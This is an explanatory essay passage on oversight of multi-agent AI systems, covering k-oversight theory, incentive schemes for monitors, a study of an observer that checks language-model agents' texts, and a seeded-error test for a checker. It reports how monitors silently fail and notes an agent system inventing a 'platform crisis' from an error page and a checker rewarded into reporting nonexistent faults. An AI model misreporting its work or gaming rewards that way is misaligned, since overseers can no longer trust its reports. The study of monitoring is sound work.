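The chain can also form a circle, with no agent at the top. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) defines the conditions for agents to protect one another in this way. It represents a decision process as a map of states. One agent chooses the next step at each state, and some final states are marked as harmful.

An agent is responsible for a harm, in their sense, if at some point beforehand it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the other agents did. A process has *k*-oversight if every route to a harmful outcome has at least *k* responsible agents.

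Suppose three factories must each dump one load of waste in a lake, and the fish in a lake die if it receives two loads. Factory 1 can use lake A or B, factory 2 can use B or C, and factory 3 can use A or C. They choose in order. If factory 1 picks A and factory 2 picks C, factory 3 will kill fish whichever lake it picks. Factory 2 could have picked B, but factory 3 might then have picked A and killed the fish there. No factory alone could have guaranteed that no fish would die, so none is responsible by this definition.

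If one company controls factories 2 and 3, it can always send the remaining loads to the two unused lakes. That company is then responsible for any dead fish, and the process has 1-oversight.

A small agent stack can have 2-oversight. Suppose a planner chooses the dates for a sales figure, and a checker then releases or blocks the figure. The harm is that the director receives a figure for the wrong quarter. The planner can prevent this by choosing the right dates, and the checker can by blocking the figure.

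Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control gives a process *k*-oversight, then some division among just *k* agents does too. The proof assigns every state a number, roughly how many more bad choices it would take to make the harm unavoidable. No step lowers the number by more than one, and every decision state offers at least one step that doesn't lower it. Agent 1 controls the states numbered 1, agent 2 controls those numbered 2, and so on up to *k*. To reach a harmful outcome, the process has to pass through every number from *k* down to 1, and at each one the agent in control could have chosen a step that didn't lower the number.

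A computer can find these numbers by working backwards from the harmful outcomes. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the map, so the method stays practical for fairly large maps.

However, someone has to draw the map and mark the harmful outcomes before the method can be used. Responsibility in the theory also depends on whether an agent had a strategy that would have worked, not on whether it had any reason to use it. The sales checker counts as responsible because it could have blocked the figure, even though nothing in its brief suggested that it should. A checker that blocked every figure would also prevent the harm, but the director would never get an answer.

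Mohsen and Naumov present 2-oversight as protection against one unreliable agent, but it works only if the other agent recognises the danger. In the terms used earlier, *k*-oversight ensures that several agents have the authority to stop a harm, but they may still lack the information or the ability. For example, if both agents believe the same wrong brief, neither will use its authority.

### Monitors who might not do the work

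*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) studies a monitor who may be tempted not to look. The working paper (Rahman, 2010) begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. Only Bob will know whether he counted. He has no reason to count if Ann pays him a flat wage, and if she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting.

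In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes some money out on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts.

Rahman then adds a worker, called Friday, and a monitor, called Robinson. The owner usually tells Friday to work but sometimes secretly tells him to shirk, and Robinson gets paid only if his report matches Friday's orders. Suppose Friday has orders to shirk on one day in ten. In Rahman's scheme, Robinson earns $1.11 for correctly reporting work, $10 for correctly reporting shirking, and nothing for a wrong report. If he watches, he averages $2 a day. If he rests and gives the same report every day, he averages $1 and saves effort worth another $1, so he gains nothing by resting. Slightly higher payments would make watching the better choice.

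The owner already knows the right answer and so needs no second monitor to check Robinson. Rahman also considers a monitor who departs undetectably from his instructions. The monitor's reports would then contain the same information as proper monitoring, so they would still expose a lazy worker. The monitor might also depart undetectably from that behaviour, and so on, but Rahman shows that this regress ends if, for example, the agents have a limited number of choices.

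Many organisations already test monitors like this. The US Transportation Security Administration puts images of bombs on airport inspectors' X-ray screens. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, jobs that involve judging pictures sometimes include pictures whose quality is already known.

The scheme works only if Friday keeps his orders secret from Robinson, because otherwise both can avoid work. Rarer tests also need larger payments. If Friday shirked on one day in a hundred, Robinson would have to earn $100 for catching it. In Ann's restaurant, Bob would lose his wage if he reported a real theft on a night when Ann had taken nothing. He will report a mismatch only if he thinks Ann is more likely than a thief to have caused it, so her secret withdrawals have to be more common than real thefts.

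These theories assume that people choose whether to follow the rules. Hurwicz divides possible actions into legal and illegal strategies, and regards enforcement as successful when the illegal ones are less attractive. But a planner that misreads "last quarter" hasn't chosen to break a rule, and the sales checker did all the work in its brief. Neither agent had the start date of the fiscal year, and a larger reward wouldn't have supplied it.

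Incentives could still matter when developers train a checker. If training rewards the checker for every fault it reports, it may learn to report faults that aren't there, much as Bob would if he got a bonus for mismatches. For honest errors, the test itself is the more useful part of Rahman's idea, because a principal who knows the right answer can measure how often a checker misses a fault, whether from laziness, ignorance or a missing document.

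### An observer with ten silent failures of its own

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tested a checker on known faults and then kept a record of the checker's own failures. The checker, which Wu calls an observer, reads the texts that a system of language-model agents produces for its user and looks for internal errors that the system has turned into convincing prose. In one case, the system received an error page and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" that didn't exist.

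Five rules in ordinary code search a finished text for signs such as error codes. If a rule fires, a language model examines the text and must quote its evidence word for word. Wu built the rules from past failures and tested each one on a real case it should catch, then switched the rule off to confirm that the case would get through. Wu tested them this way because 67 other checks in the same system had once run for months on empty text.

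| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Known failures caught | 6 of 6 |
| Sound texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 4 |
| New kinds of failure caught by the rules | 0 of 4 |
| Past incidents that left no text for the observer to read | 16 of 24 |
| Texts flagged in 12 days of live use | 0 |

The six successes show that the rules work on the failures they were built from. The absence of false alarms means little with only four sound texts, since a checker that wrongly flagged half of all sound texts would still flag none of the four about 6% of the time. The quiet period does not show that the observer works either, because there may have been nothing to find. Wu committed in advance not to count silence as success, and reports the live accuracy of the observer's alarms as undefined.

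During the study, the observer had ten silent failures of its own. It read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete text and reported that the text was cut off. Its automated tests added invented failures to the real records for about two months. The setting meant to give its verdicts any effect wasn't connected. After Wu fixed that, the verdicts still reached the scoring step too late to change the score.

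The observer caught none of the ten failures in its ordinary operation, although one of its remarks gave Wu a clue. Wu found them by auditing the code, checking the setup before relying on it, and reading the observer's reports sceptically.

Later audits found similar faults in the system's other checks. One check reported that a log was fine even after somebody had deleted all of it. A weekly health check passed for three months while testing the backup model instead of the main one. Like the checker in the wrong-quarter run, it gave a correct result about the wrong thing. In the audits, Wu asked what each check would report if the thing it was checking had already failed. A developer could ask the same about any checker in a stack.

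The study covers one system, and its author, Wu, built the observer, labelled the cases and judged the results with help from Claude. Wu acknowledges this as a weakness. The faults studied were also in finished texts rather than in a planner's brief.

### How to seed a wrong sales quarter

A developer could test a checker on planner errors in a similar way. The test might start with 200 past requests for which the principal has confirmed the correct brief. In half the briefs, the developer changes one detail but keeps the brief plausible. For example, fiscal quarters become calendar quarters, or sales net of returns become gross sales. One model then rewords all 200 briefs so that the altered ones don't stand out in style.

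Workers carry out every brief correctly, so the only faults are in the plans. The checker sees exactly what it would see in normal use and doesn't know which briefs are wrong. The results go to the developer, so that no director acts on a false figure.

The developer counts how many wrong briefs and how many right ones the checker rejects. A catch should count only if the checker names the altered detail, because a checker can reject a wrong brief for an irrelevant reason. The developer also records whether the objection stopped the figure. Repeating the test while varying the checker's information and powers helps show why errors get through.

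| Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The checker finds the wrong quarter only when it has the fiscal calendar | Missing information |
| It has the calendar and still passes the figure | Lack of ability |
| It names the wrong quarter, but the figure goes out anyway | Lack of authority |
| It rejects right and wrong briefs equally often | General suspicion, not detection |

Some of the requests should come in pairs with identical briefs, like those of the two companies with different fiscal years. If a checker that is supposed to see only the brief rejects the wrong ones clearly more often than the right ones over many pairs, something else is revealing the answer, perhaps a file name.

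Suppose the checker rejects 60 of the 100 wrong briefs for the right reason and 5 of the 100 correct ones. With samples of this size, the true catch rate could reasonably be between 50% and 70%, and the false-alarm rate between 2% and 11%.

The test has far more wrong briefs than normal work would, so the developer has to adjust for that. If 10% of real briefs are wrong, the same rates give 60 catches and 45 false alarms in 1,000 requests. If only 1% are wrong, they give 6 catches and about 50 false alarms. The test can't show what share of real briefs are wrong, because the developer decided how many test briefs to alter.

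A test with seeded errors also can't show how the checker would handle an error that nobody thought to seed. The rules in Wu's observer caught every known kind of failure and none of the new ones. If the sales checker later finds 12 real planner errors, the developer might conclude from its 60% catch rate that there were 20 in total. That holds only if real errors are as easy to catch as the seeded ones, and the errors that people overlook are probably harder to catch.

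The test still depends on the principal, but she can check 200 briefs carefully instead of glancing at thousands. If she confirms a brief with the wrong dates, the checker's objection to it will count as a false alarm.
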